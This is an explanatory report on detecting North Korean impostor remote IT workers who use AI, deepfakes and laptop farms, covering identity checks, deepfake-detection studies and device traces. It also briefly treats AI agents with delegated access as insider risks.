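# Detecting AI-assisted impostor workers and managing AI agents as insider threats

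## Background: impostor workers, AI agents and insider threats

An insider threat is the risk that someone or something with authorised access harms an organisation, intentionally or not. A familiar example is an employee who copies the customer list before leaving for a competitor. Remote work and AI have added two more. Some companies have hired impostors who use AI to pass the interview and do the job. Companies also give AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and data) the kind of credentials and access that only staff used to have. In both cases, the employer has granted the access itself, so the threat is already past any defences designed to keep outsiders out.

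### What counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. An insider threat is the risk that such a person will use their access to do harm, knowingly or unknowingly.

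Insiders are commonly sorted into malicious, negligent and compromised, a division Security Magazine follows. A malicious insider abuses access on purpose, for money or out of a grudge. A negligent insider causes harm unintentionally, for instance by pasting confidential files into an AI tool that the company has not approved. CISA's guide for employers, revised in September 2026, warns of this practice, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, but an outsider has taken over the person's password or device and is acting through it.

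CISA's list is slightly different. It separates carelessness from accidents, adds categories for vendors and for insiders who collude with outsiders, and has no category for compromised insiders. An impostor fits several of these categories at once. The impostor acts in bad faith from the first day, anyone who has lent their name to the job is colluding with an outsider, and the company laptop is technically compromised because a stranger operates it from another continent.

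CISA's definition also refers to a "person", which excludes software. Security Magazine counts AI agents with delegated privileges as insiders, and Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, took the same view in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. Agents have no debts or grudges, so classifying insiders by motive does not fit them neatly.

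### Four cases to keep apart

Public discussion tends to run together four situations that call for different responses:

1. An impostor worker, meaning a person who gets or holds a job under a false, stolen or borrowed identity, uses AI to win the job or to do it.
2. A genuine employee uses AI without telling the employer.
3. The employer deploys an AI agent and gives it access.
4. An AI agent works unannounced, behind a real person's account or an invented identity.

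With an impostor, the lie is about who the worker is. Take the AI away and the employer still has a stranger on its network. A genuine employee who keeps quiet about AI has told no such lie. The possible wrongs there are a broken policy, leaked data or work that nobody has checked, and where the employer has no policy there may be no wrong at all. (Undisclosed AI use is the general term for work that AI produces without the employer's knowledge, whether or not the worker's identity is genuine.)

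A company that installs an AI agent knows it is dealing with an agent, so the main concern is how much the agent can access. The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that a person or agent gets only the access its current task needs. An unannounced agent is harder to manage because the employer chose the account's permissions for a human and believes a human is using them.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. An employee who starts by asking a chatbot for help and ends up letting an agent run the work account overnight has moved from undisclosed use to an unannounced agent without deciding to at any one moment. An impostor can do the same. The evidence is very uneven across the four categories. In the prosecutions described below, the workers behind the false names are people, and the human impostor is the one whose methods investigators know in detail.

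### How the North Korean scheme works

The best documented impostors work for North Korea (officially the DPRK). UN sanctions forbid other countries to give North Koreans work permits, and required governments to send home by December 2019 any who were earning money on their territory. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a joint body of eleven governments, explains these rules in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). North Korea still sends programmers abroad, mostly to China, and has them take remote jobs under other people's names. They work in teams of four or five, and a defector put the quota at $10,000 a month for each worker, according to Gerut's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (2025).

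Impostor workers need an identity, which they may steal, rent or make up. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who pleaded guilty in November 2025, ran a business selling Americans' stolen identities, which his customers used to get hired at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that workers at one North Korean firm in the Chinese border city of Dandong took images of Chinese identity cards from the internet, put their own portraits on them, and often looked up the real owners on LinkedIn to copy their career histories. Other workers prefer to use someone else's established account. One message, found in the research for Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, offered freelance programmers 10% of the earnings for the use of their account and computer. PurpleDelta is the security company's name for the North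 Korean workers.

Operators then apply for jobs in bulk. Between late 2024 and early 2025, one group that Recorded Future watched applied to more than 1,100 companies, about 80% of them in North America. Operators sometimes sent 60 or more applications a day, including several for the same post under different names, and kept spreadsheets to track which persona had applied where. The monitoring team describes one worker who ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States and used some of them as references for others. Impostors can also reach an employer through a supplier. Erick Ntekereze Prince, who pleaded guilty in Florida, supplied "certified" IT workers to American firms through his company, knowing that the workers were abroad and using false identities.

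Workers may attend the interview themselves, reading answers from a chatbot or covering their face with a deepfake (AI-generated or altered video, audio or images showing a person who is not there). They may also have someone else attend. Stand-ins can also get workers through checks that require physical presence. Two of three Americans who pleaded guilty in Georgia, one of them a serving soldier, appeared for drug tests in place of the hired workers.

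After making an offer, the company expects to send a laptop to an address in the country where the new employee claims to live. The scheme most needs a facilitator at this point. A facilitator is a person paid to lend an identity, attend interviews, host a laptop or receive wages for an impostor. The worker gives the facilitator's address from the start, or asks for a late change of address, citing a medical or family emergency. A laptop farm is a home or office where a facilitator keeps employers' laptops online so that workers elsewhere can control them.

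The best-known laptop farm belonged to Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona. Investigators who searched her house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops, stored with notes matching each one to a company and an identity, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She had shipped another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The companies that employed the workers using her laptops included an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker, one of the five largest television networks and, according to its own statement to the court, Nike. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

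The worker now has to operate a laptop in somebody else's house, either through remote-desktop software such as AnyDesk, which the facilitator installs on it, or through a KVM-over-IP (keyboard, video and mouse) device. This small piece of hardware plugs into the laptop's video and USB ports, sends the screen image to the worker over the internet, and passes the worker's keystrokes and mouse movements back. The laptop treats the device as an ordinary monitor and keyboard, so nobody has to install anything on the laptop. With either method, the company's own laptop connects to its network from a home internet connection in roughly the right place.

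Some of these people then do the job adequately. Recorded Future obtained recordings in which a manager praises an operator's code and, in the same conversation, complains about last-minute absences. The absences occurred because operators worked under several names at once, and when a job interview for one name clashed with a staff meeting for another, they tended to choose the interview.

Facilitators also handle the workers' wages. Chapman received direct deposits into her own accounts, forged payroll cheques that came in other people's names, and sent money overseas. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities as earned by the Americans whose identities the workers were using. Prosecutors in a Massachusetts case say two New Jersey men set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts, which made the workers look like employees of legitimate American businesses and gave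 employers accounts to pay into.

Impostor workers may write adequate code, but they can also exploit the access their jobs give them. In the Massachusetts case, according to the Justice Department, a conspirator abroad took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor between January and April 2024. Georgia prosecutors allege that two workers waited until their employers trusted them with virtual currency and then stole it in early 2022. They allegedly took about $175,000 from a Serbian company and about $740,000 from one in Atlanta, the larger sum by altering the source code of two smart contracts (programs that hold and move the currency automatically). Before the thefts, one of the two had recommended a colleague, another North Korean, whom the Serbian company hired.

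Extortion usually comes after dismissal. Dismissed workers used to offer references for their other personas, hoping the company would rehire them. The security firm Mandiant told the monitoring team that since October 2024, more of them have threatened to publish their former employer's data or give it to a competitor. The Treasury Department adds that some have planted malware. The employer may also have breached sanctions by paying their wages.

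### What changed by October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the FBI updated its public warning to describe a scheme that depends far more on hired help. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), the workers now keep more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each, so that they lose less in each raid. Seizures are consistent with this. Chapman had more than 90 laptops in one house in 2023. Searches of eight sites in October 2024 produced just over 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine a site, and searches of 21 sites in June 2025 produced roughly 137 laptops, or between six and seven a site. According to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026), agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices, or fewer than five a home. Investigators do not choose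 houses at random, and some of these were suspected farms, so the trend is only suggestive.

The FBI also describes Americans who sell a wider range of services. They appear on camera, sit interviews, attend meetings, confirm false identities, lend social media accounts with years of real activity, and give urine samples and fingerprints. Recruiters look for people short of money and falsely tell them that the client is a Chinese national who needs a temporary American presence, or an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some facilitators do not know whom they are helping. Greig notes that soldiers are a particular target as laptop hosts, and that the workers want identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance. Facilitators have also gone to companies, and to the homes of people running laptop farms, to intimidate them.

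The FBI says that North Korean workers increasingly win a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, a fraction of the salary to do all the work. They pay other freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to send out applications and sit interviews. An employer could therefore interview one person, receive identity documents belonging to another, get its code from a third and never deal with a North Korean. Eleven governments had already warned, in the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), that the use of stand-ins was growing.

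The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90% of the revenue. International Business Times UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*, summarising the monitoring team's findings, reports that about half the earnings go back to Pyongyang. Both estimates could be right, since a state agency can hold money in China or Russia without sending it home, but neither is detailed enough to show whether they are.

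Raids have not ended these schemes. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the Texas operation, expected it to have a limited effect, mostly in the area of the raids.

### How large it is

Court cases provide the firmest numbers, although some of them are still allegations.

| Case | Employers | Identities misused | Money | Outcome or stage |
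|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona (IRS) | 309 in the US, 2 elsewhere | 68 | over $17 million | 102 months in prison, July 2025 |
| Massachusetts indictment (Justice Department) | over 100 | over 80 | over $5 million | charges announced June 2025 |
| Five pleas in Georgia, Florida and Washington, DC (Justice Department) | over 136 | over 18 | over $2.2 million | guilty pleas, November 2025 |
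| Ohio indictment (Otto) | over 70 | over 25 | about $3 million | charges announced October 2026 |

The money averaged about $55,000 per employer in Chapman's case and less in the others. That is well short of a year's pay for an American software developer, so many of these jobs were probably brief or part-time. Six facilitators in Massachusetts earned at least $696,000 between them, while one of the men in Georgia earned only $3,450. Prosecutors had charged more than 40 people over such schemes by June 2026, according to *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* by Fisch, Junck and colleagues.

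The national totals are all estimates. The most often repeated is nearly $800 million for 2024, from the Treasury Department's March 2026 sanctions notice, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, which does not explain how the figure was calculated. The figure is at the top of the monitoring team's range for the same year, which International Business Times UK reports as $350 million to $800 million. An older UN estimate was $250 million to $600 million a year.

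The top estimate of $800 million a year looks high given the estimated size of the workforce. The monitoring team counted 1,000 to 2,000 workers outside North Korea in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 inside it, a total of 3,200 at most. Each would have to earn $250,000 a year to bring in $800 million. The defector's quota comes to $120,000 a year, and the Justice Department puts the most that individuals have earned at $300,000. At the quota, 3,200 workers would bring in $384 million, near the bottom of the range. This check is rough because the team calls its headcount conservative, a UN panel in 2023 thought there might be as many as 10,000 workers abroad, and a worker who subcontracts can hold more jobs than one person could do. But $800 million is better read as an upper estimate than as a measurement. The four cases in the table add up to about $27 million over several years, so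 either prosecutors have seen only a small part of the business or the totals are too high.

CrowdStrike's count is different because it comes from the firm's own caseload. Gerut reports that CrowdStrike found the workers had got into more than 320 companies in the twelve months to mid-2025, up 220% on the year before. A firm's caseload can rise because there are more impostors or because more customers start looking for them.

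### Others who work under false or shared identities

These estimates cover only people connected to North Korea, but other remote workers also deceive employers. Didenko's customers included both North Koreans and other overseas IT workers. An ordinary candidate who doubts his own skills can hire a proxy interviewee, who sits the interview in his place, as easily as a sanctions evader can. The contract then carries the worker's real name, but the person who was interviewed never starts work. Other employees use their own names but secretly hold two or more full-time jobs.

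Impostor workers are hard for employers to identify because similar behavior can have different causes. The operators Recorded Future described missed meetings because they were busy working under other identities. A person with a secret second job also misses meetings, and so does a parent with a sick child. A missed meeting is at best an indicator, an observable fact that makes an insider threat more likely but does not prove it. The FBI warns that aggressive measures against North Korean workers carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and turning away qualified applicants.

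Four measures help in assessing an indicator. Recall is the share of real cases that the indicator catches. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real cases. The false positive rate is the share of honest workers it flags. The base rate is the share of real cases in the group being checked, before considering any evidence. The base rate must be very small among the existing staff of most companies, since there are only a few thousand North Korean workers worldwide. It may be much higher among applications for a remote programming job, because one group of operators can send 60 in a day.

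## Checking a remote applicant's identity

Fortune (2025) reported that the head of Pindrop, an information security company, looked into 827 applications for a software developer job and found that about 100 of them (about 12%) used fake identities. This rate comes from one vacancy at one firm and does not apply to every employer.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe how thorough an identity check can be. NIST wrote them for services that verify people before opening online accounts. Private employers don't have to follow them, but can ask their identity-checking suppliers to. The guidelines divide the check into three steps. Resolution establishes which real person the applicant claims to be, validation establishes that the documents are genuine and the details correct, and verification establishes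 that the applicant is the documents' rightful owner. An applicant can pass all three steps honestly and then let someone else do the job.

### Application data

The easiest checks use information the applicant has already sent. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises employers to record the internet address behind each application and look up whether the phone number belongs to an internet calling service. A plausible address and number prove very little, since an impostor can get them through a VPN or a facilitator's home connection. Many honest people also use VPNs and internet phone numbers, so finding one only justifies asking the applicant about it.

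An employer learns more by comparing applications with one another. Microsoft found North Korean workers using slightly altered versions of the same AI-generated portrait on résumés under different names. The same workers used AI tools to extract the required skills from job adverts and fitted their invented careers to them, so employers can no longer infer much from a close match between résumé and advert. A reverse image search doesn't burden an honest applicant. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, the security company Huntress' account of its 2026 investigations, describes one that traced an employee's picture, in which the face had been altered, to a stranger's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub.

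The eleven-country *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, dated 31 July 2026, has one checklist for freelance platforms and another for whoever is hiring. Platforms can see signs that a single employer cannot: several accounts opened with the same identity document or from the same internet address, one account used from many addresses in a short time, a payment account in somebody else's name, or frequent changes of name and bank details. The alert also lists very long logins, implausible total hours worked, and reviews that users wrote about themselves as signs for platforms to look for.

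The signs for hirers are fewer, and honest people show all of them.

| Warning sign in the alert | Who else may show it |
|---|---|
| Errors or odd phrasing that suggest machine translation | People writing in a second language |
| A face that does not match the photo ID, or video that looks manipulated | People with an old photo or a poor connection |
| Refusal to join video meetings | People with a disability or no private room |
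| An offer to work below the market rate | Beginners and people in cheaper places |
| Signs that several people operate the account | Small agencies and freelancers who share work |
| A request for payment in cryptocurrency | People whose banks handle foreign payments badly |

The eleven governments treat these signs as grounds for suspicion when several apply to the same applicant. They caution, however, that North Koreans may use translation services or large language models to write convincing profiles and messages, which weakens the language sign. An impostor with a chatbot now writes smooth English, so a clumsy profile is more likely to come from an honest foreigner who wrote it unaided. Checking for clumsy English therefore catches fewer impostors but still flags honest applicants.

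Lists of suspect names are even worse. The FBI says they are unreliable and warns that they block qualified applicants and can hurt victims of identity theft. The names often belong to real people, who may have trouble finding work for years after the impostor has switched to another name.

### Identity documents

A document check can show that a passport or licence looks genuine and that its details match official records. NIST allows an automated checker to accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and to reject up to one in ten genuine ones, whose holders would then need a second look. It also requires the service to photograph the document live, confirm that a physical document is present, and compare any machine-readable strip or barcode with the printed text. But many employers accept emailed pictures, which anyone can edit.

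The case that Huntress investigated in February 2026 shows how convincing such pictures can look individually. An Australian partner company suspected that three employees in healthcare were North Koreans posing as Chinese nationals. Huntress found photographs of a passport, a resident identity card and an electricity bill in the cloud folders of two of the employees, who appeared to have used them when they were hired. Nothing in the photographs looked wrong at first glance, and the investigators then compared the two sets.

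Both people had photographed their documents from exactly the same angle. Both passports were issued in Shenzhen, one day apart. The identity cards came from the same police station and were valid for the same period, and both holders lived on the same street. The photo metadata (details a phone stores inside each picture) showed the same model of iPhone and passport photographs taken eight minutes apart. It also showed a clock set three hours ahead of UTC, although China is eight hours ahead. The two pictures of the back of the identity card appeared to show the same card, with the same visible damage.

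Both files contained the same person's damaged card, and both electricity bills contained the nonsense words "dlutter" and "hassic" and links to the website of an electricity company in Arizona. Most of the other similarities could be innocent, since two friends from one street could renew their papers in the same week and borrow a phone to photograph them on holiday, but that would not explain the card or the bills. The logins were also suspicious. All three accounts repeatedly connected through Astrill VPN, a service already linked to North Korean workers, and less than half of their activity fell within expected working hours.

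A recruiter who looks at one file at a time will miss these overlaps. Comparing new documents with those of earlier hires requires no extra effort from honest applicants, but the employer has to keep sensitive records to do this. Forgers can also learn from their mistakes. Metadata is easy to remove, and messaging apps will have stripped it from many honest applicants' pictures.

In August 2026, on the computer of a recently hired sales and marketing employee, Huntress found a forgery that was harder to detect. Every identification number on the documents was valid. The name, date of birth and location matched those of a real person, but that person's police photograph, which was online, showed a different face. Someone had apparently replaced the portrait on a real person's documents and overlaid a digital signature. Microsoft has seen North Korean workers use a face-swapping app to replace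 portraits this way. Checking the numbers would not reveal the forgery, and neither would comparing the applicant with the document, because the document shows the applicant's face. Comparing the applicant with the portrait held by the issuing authority would reveal it, and NIST permits services to use such records where they can get them.

E-Verify has a similar weakness, because this US government service compares a new hire's details with official records, and a stolen identity with correct details may match. The FBI says only that E-Verify, a US passport, several forms of identification or live verification "can raise friction" for these workers. Such checks also make hiring harder for honest people who have no passport or have just changed their name, and an employer that insists on one particular document may violate discrimination law. NIST's remedy for people who lack the usual papers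 is a trusted referee, a trained person who can weigh other evidence. Earlier FBI guidance suggests that people who fear someone is using their identity place a Self-Lock on it through E-Verify, to stop others from using it to get work.

Huntress suggests asking new employees to have their documents notarised. A notary who meets the applicant and handles the original can catch an edited scan, though this requires a fee and a trip. The notary's stamp could also be forged, so someone has to confirm it with the notary.

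### Live video and deepfakes

A video call is supposed to show that the applicant is a real person with the face on the document. Face-swapping software can undermine this check. It finds the operator's face in each webcam frame, generates another person's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into the picture. The false face follows the operator's movements, so the operator can nod, frown and answer questions during the call. A Unit 42 researcher with no experience of image manipulation produced a passable face swap in 70 minutes, using single photographs of invented people and a graphics card bought in 2020.

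The slowest step was setting up a virtual camera, a program that video-call software treats as an ordinary webcam. A virtual camera allows an injection attack, in which the impostor feeds fake video into the software. In a presentation attack, the impostor holds a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of a real camera. A check for mask edges or screen glare will find neither in an injected video. Looking for virtual cameras helps, but Huntress found that one suspected impostor had used a USB capture card, a device that passes outside video to the computer as if it came from a webcam.

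Liveness checks try to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. Passive checks only analyse the picture, while active checks also require the applicant to make a movement, such as turning the head or covering an eye. For remote checks, NIST requires a system to accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks and to be tested by a laboratory under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that this standard does not cover injection through a virtual camera. A supplier can therefore advertise a good result under the standard without having shown that its product detects injection, the attack that matters most in a job interview.

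NIST's separate rules for injection require services to look for virtual cameras and tampered devices, analyse the video for signs of forgery, and record how many fakes their software missed in tests. Staff who supervise a live session must ask for unpredictable movements. NIST sets no maximum for missed injections, but it does set limits for face matching. A system may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and wrongly reject the right person at most once in 100. Results for any demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than for everyone together.

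Recruiters have mostly relied on asking candidates to put a hand in front of their face. Fortune (2025) reported that a candidate with oddly shifting skin tones refused to do this when asked by Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of Vidoc Security Lab, and that another candidate left the call as soon as a recruiter made a similar request. Unit 42 judged the hand test the most effective available, because the software it tried could not rebuild a half-covered face.

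The advice may already be out of date. Firc and colleagues recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 and used two free tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, to swap in other people's faces in the other 72. They ran an existing detector on the sessions while the volunteers sat still and again while they made random movements. They measured its performance by AUC, which is how reliably a detector ranks fakes above genuine videos, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detector's AUC was 0.878 when people sat still and averaged 0.988 across the movements.

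Covering part of the face, however, made the detector worse against FaceFusion, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for sitting still. This is probably because the researchers had switched on an option that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered, but they did not test with the option off. Turning the head seemed to help most against FaceFusion, while smiling or raising the eyebrows made no clear difference. The test included only six people, so the ranking of movements could easily change. Asking for an unpredictable series of movements is safer than relying on any single trick that recruiters have shared online.

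The complete system, which also required people to finish each movement in time, missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. That 11% false positive rate would be hard to accept if failure meant losing a job. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and sat in good light, so some real applicants would probably fare worse. The attacks took about a second longer per movement than the genuine sessions, but an employer that treated delay as evidence would also flag people with slow connections. Applicants who cannot make the movements need another way to pass, as do those who do not want to hand over facial data, which privacy law may protect.

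#### How well people spot fakes

Studies from 2026 suggest that recruiters would miss many deepfakes and suspect many real people, though many recruiters believe they would notice a fake. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* collected 780 judgements, half of them on real videos. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* tested 24 people. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues had about 118 volunteers, mostly technical students, judge silent five-second clips from three collections.

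| Study and material | Fakes caught (recall) | Real videos called fake |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) | 72% | 21% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) | 73% | 12% |
| Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*: face swaps and animated faces | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| The same study: a second collection of altered videos | 69.8% | 27.2% |
| The same study: videos generated entirely by AI | 52.6% | 24.0% |

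People in the 780-judgement study were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, so a recruiter's confidence is a poor guide to whether a video is real. Still photographs are harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of fake face images, reports that untrained people often did little better than guess. Looking real is therefore no reason to trust a résumé portrait.

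The lowest figure in the table comes from fully generated videos. The freely available models behind many of them took between 3 and 33 minutes to produce each video on a powerful data-centre processor, so they suit a recorded video application better than a conversation. Results for face swaps varied widely. The volunteers caught 69% of the clips made with FaceFusion but only 20 of 46 made with a tool called InSwapper. An interviewer has some advantages over these volunteers, including sound, more time and the chance to ask the applicant to move. But the volunteers knew that some of the videos were fake, and an interviewer usually has no such warning.

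#### How well software spots fakes

Automated detectors do very well on the kind of material they were trained on but can do much worse on newer fakes. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on an established collection of face manipulations and then on new generated videos. The best performer on the established collection fell from an AUC of 0.943 to 0.498, no better than chance. None of the nine scored above 0.697 on the new videos. Old training data accounts for part of the drop, since retraining one detector on output from a newer generator improved its average result. However, retraining it on output from two other generators did not improve that result.

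Detectors also do worse on deepfakes taken from the internet. In earlier tests on a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, three open-source detectors were 61 to 69% accurate, and the best commercial one was 82% accurate. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 81% accuracy on the same collection after adjusting the settings of a simple open-source method, so paying for a detector does not guarantee much of an advantage. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lose roughly half their AUC on this collection.

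In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on a set of more than 500,000 fake images they had built, and fewer than half scored above 0.6. Ordinary image compression made some of them considerably worse, which is a problem for interviews because video-call software compresses everything it sends. Firc and colleagues got good results on live face swaps, but in a laboratory, with the video going straight to their own server. An employer can reasonably run another check when a detector raises an alarm, but rejecting someone on the alarm alone would be hard to defend.

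### References and background checks

A reference can confirm that someone with the applicant's name held a certain job. In 2025, the FBI advised contacting former employers and schools directly, according to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025). The recruiter should find each phone number independently, because the one on the résumé may reach someone working with the impostor. Unit 42 has seen impostor workers build websites for invented companies that were good enough to pass a basic background check.

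If an applicant has stolen a real person's identity, the university confirms the degree, the former employer confirms the dates, and the criminal record check comes back clean, because the records are the victim's. Asking a former manager what the applicant was like to work with and what they built is more useful than confirming dates. This check is also harder for honest applicants to satisfy, since their old employers may have closed or may refuse to say anything beyond the dates.

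Some interviewers ask about the applicant's home town. Unit 42 notes that some workers could not answer basic questions about life beyond their résumés. Others prepare answers, and a chatbot can help with questions they didn't expect. NIST does not accept knowledge questions as proof of identity.

Contract work, which the FBI (2025) calls a common way in for North Korean workers, adds a further gap because the client takes the staffing agency's word that it has checked the person. Unit 42 advises clients to specify which checks the agency must make and to keep the right to inspect the documents.

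### Meeting in person

Meeting the applicant in person removes the deepfake problem. In a 2026 case in Tokyo, an IT company interviewed an applicant whose picture and voice seemed irregular, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1421*. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recounts that the applicant withdrew when the company required attendance in person, and that later checks linked the identity to a real executive. The paper uses the case to argue that recognising a fake and preventing a deception are separate achievements. The company prevented the deception without proving that the video was fake, because it asked for something the impostor could not supply.

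NIST reserves its highest level of assurance for this kind of check. A trained agent deals with the applicant at a controlled site and collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. The agent can be in the room or work through a supervised kiosk, so an employer without a local office could use someone else's premises. Calls for face-to-face interviews have increased. *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026) reports one made after a North Korean in a remote IT job infiltrated and blackmailed a large firm.

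An in-person check burdens honest applicants more than any other check. It may require a day's leave, a long journey or childcare, and it is hardest on those who most need remote work. Employers can reduce this burden by paying for travel and asking only finalists to come.

Identity checks still fail against a facilitator who lends his own identity. He passes the document check, the face match, the liveness check and the notary because his passport, face and fingerprints are genuine. The eleven governments warn that North Korean workers now use stand-ins for in-person meetings as well as interviews.

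### Delivering the laptop

Sending the laptop to a confirmed address links the job to a physical location. NIST's guidelines suggest confirming the address by mailing a code to the one in the person's records and asking the applicant to provide the code. If the identity is stolen, the letter may reach the victim and alert them to the fraud. Unit 42 recommends watching for forwarding services and for several employees' devices going to one address.

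The second of these checks is becoming less effective as laptop farms get smaller, and a home with a single laptop will never trigger it. A facilitator who works under his own name can also receive the code and the laptop at his real address. Honest people can fail these checks because they have moved, are staying with relatives or live with a colleague. For anyone who lives near an office, the employer can avoid most of these problems by checking the same identity document and handing over the laptop in person. This confirms who collected the laptop, but someone else could use it later.

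### Tying the verified person to the work

Even when a willing facilitator has passed every check, the employer still needs to confirm that the person it verified is the person doing the job. The FBI recommends verifying identity throughout employment for this reason. The simplest method is to compare the person at each stage. Unit 42 suggests that the hiring manager, who knows the face from the interview, should compare it with the identity document and with the person on camera. The manager is well placed to notice if someone else attends meetings after the interview, provided that people have their cameras on. Honest workers lose some privacy at home, and a changed hairstyle or a bad camera will occasionally lead a manager to question an honest worker's identity.

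A facilitator who attends every meeting himself also defeats this check, so the manager has to test whether the person on camera did the work. The manager can ask them to explain a decision in last week's code and then change that code during the call. A facilitator who has never seen the code will struggle, although a chatbot or someone speaking through an earpiece could help him answer an easy question. Some genuine employees will also struggle, because they are nervous or because they relied heavily on AI without saying so. One poor answer therefore proves little, but it is more suspicious if someone repeatedly cannot discuss work that they deliver on time and in good order.

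Login devices can also link an account to the person whose identity was checked. Unit 42 recommends authentication that requires physical possession of a device. If the employer hands over a security key in person and the key works only with its owner's fingerprint, that person has to be near the laptop whenever a login requires the key. A facilitator can still touch the key every morning for a worker in another country, but only for jobs in his own name. This makes it harder to run a laptop farm, which depends on one person looking after laptops for many workers.

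Unit 42 also advises limiting a new employee's access until they have passed further checks. This gives honest recruits a slower start and may irritate them, but it lets the employer be less suspicious in the first weeks, because an undetected impostor cannot reach much worth stealing.

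## Finding signs of an impostor on company devices and accounts

A new employee's laptop stores the names of devices that people plug into it and programs they install. The login service logs the time and internet address of each sign-in, and the email, chat and meeting systems show how much contact the employee has with colleagues. These records can suggest that somebody is controlling the laptop remotely or that several people share one account, but they don't identify the person at the keyboard. The employer then has to find the reason for any such signs.

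Investigators learned much of what they know about these traces by letting operatives in on purpose. In June 2025 a suspected North Korean worker applied for a job at Nisos, a company that investigates employment fraud. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes how the company sent a prepared laptop to the address he gave, switched on its camera and saw what looked like a closet full of other machines. About 40 devices shared the network, and 20 belonged to a laptop farm. According to Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, the company worked with law enforcement and gathered information from the operative for several months without his knowledge.

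In *Smile, You're on Camera*, Eldritch and García describe posing as a facilitator with laptops to lend. The laptops were really virtual computers that the security company ANY.RUN had set up to record every click. In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, the same researchers invented a cryptocurrency company, hired three operatives and gave them virtual desktops. They deliberately crashed the machines and cut the internet connection to keep the operatives from doing harm, so some of the recorded activity was troubleshooting.

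### Hardware and remote-access software

A KVM-over-IP device works like an ordinary screen and keyboard, but the laptop still records the device's name when someone plugs it in. Windows stores the name in its registry, with the dates the device was first and last connected. It can also log the connection as security Event 6416, which an employer can use to trigger an alert. Huntress recommends searching for names such as "PiKVM Composite Device", which refers to PiKVM, an open-source KVM-over-IP device. DTEX, which sells employee-monitoring software, reports in its *i³ Threat Advisory* that it found a similar product, TinyPilot, in most of the cases it was following at the time.

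Nisos describes PiKVM as difficult for corporate security systems to detect, while DTEX and Huntress found such devices fairly easily. The difference probably comes from how people set them up. The laptop-farm hosts in DTEX's cases were not very technical and plugged the devices in without configuring them, which left the default name visible. A renamed device could look like an ordinary keyboard and screen. The FBI adds that some workers use a second laptop to control the employer's.

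IT administrators have honest reasons to own this hardware, such as repairing machines that will not start, and so do hobbyists who use it to run computers at home. A genuine employee who has secretly moved abroad might use it to keep the work laptop at an approved address. That employee is breaking company rules and perhaps tax rules, but is not an impostor.

Remote-access software is easier to find because someone has to install it on the laptop. The FBI lists AnyDesk, TeamViewer, RustDesk, Chrome Remote Desktop and Splashtop among the programs these workers use. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* treats such software as a warning sign if it appears as soon as the worker receives the laptop and runs alongside a VPN. In the first ANY.RUN experiment, the recruiter asked for round-the-clock AnyDesk access, then used it to set up Chrome Remote Desktop.

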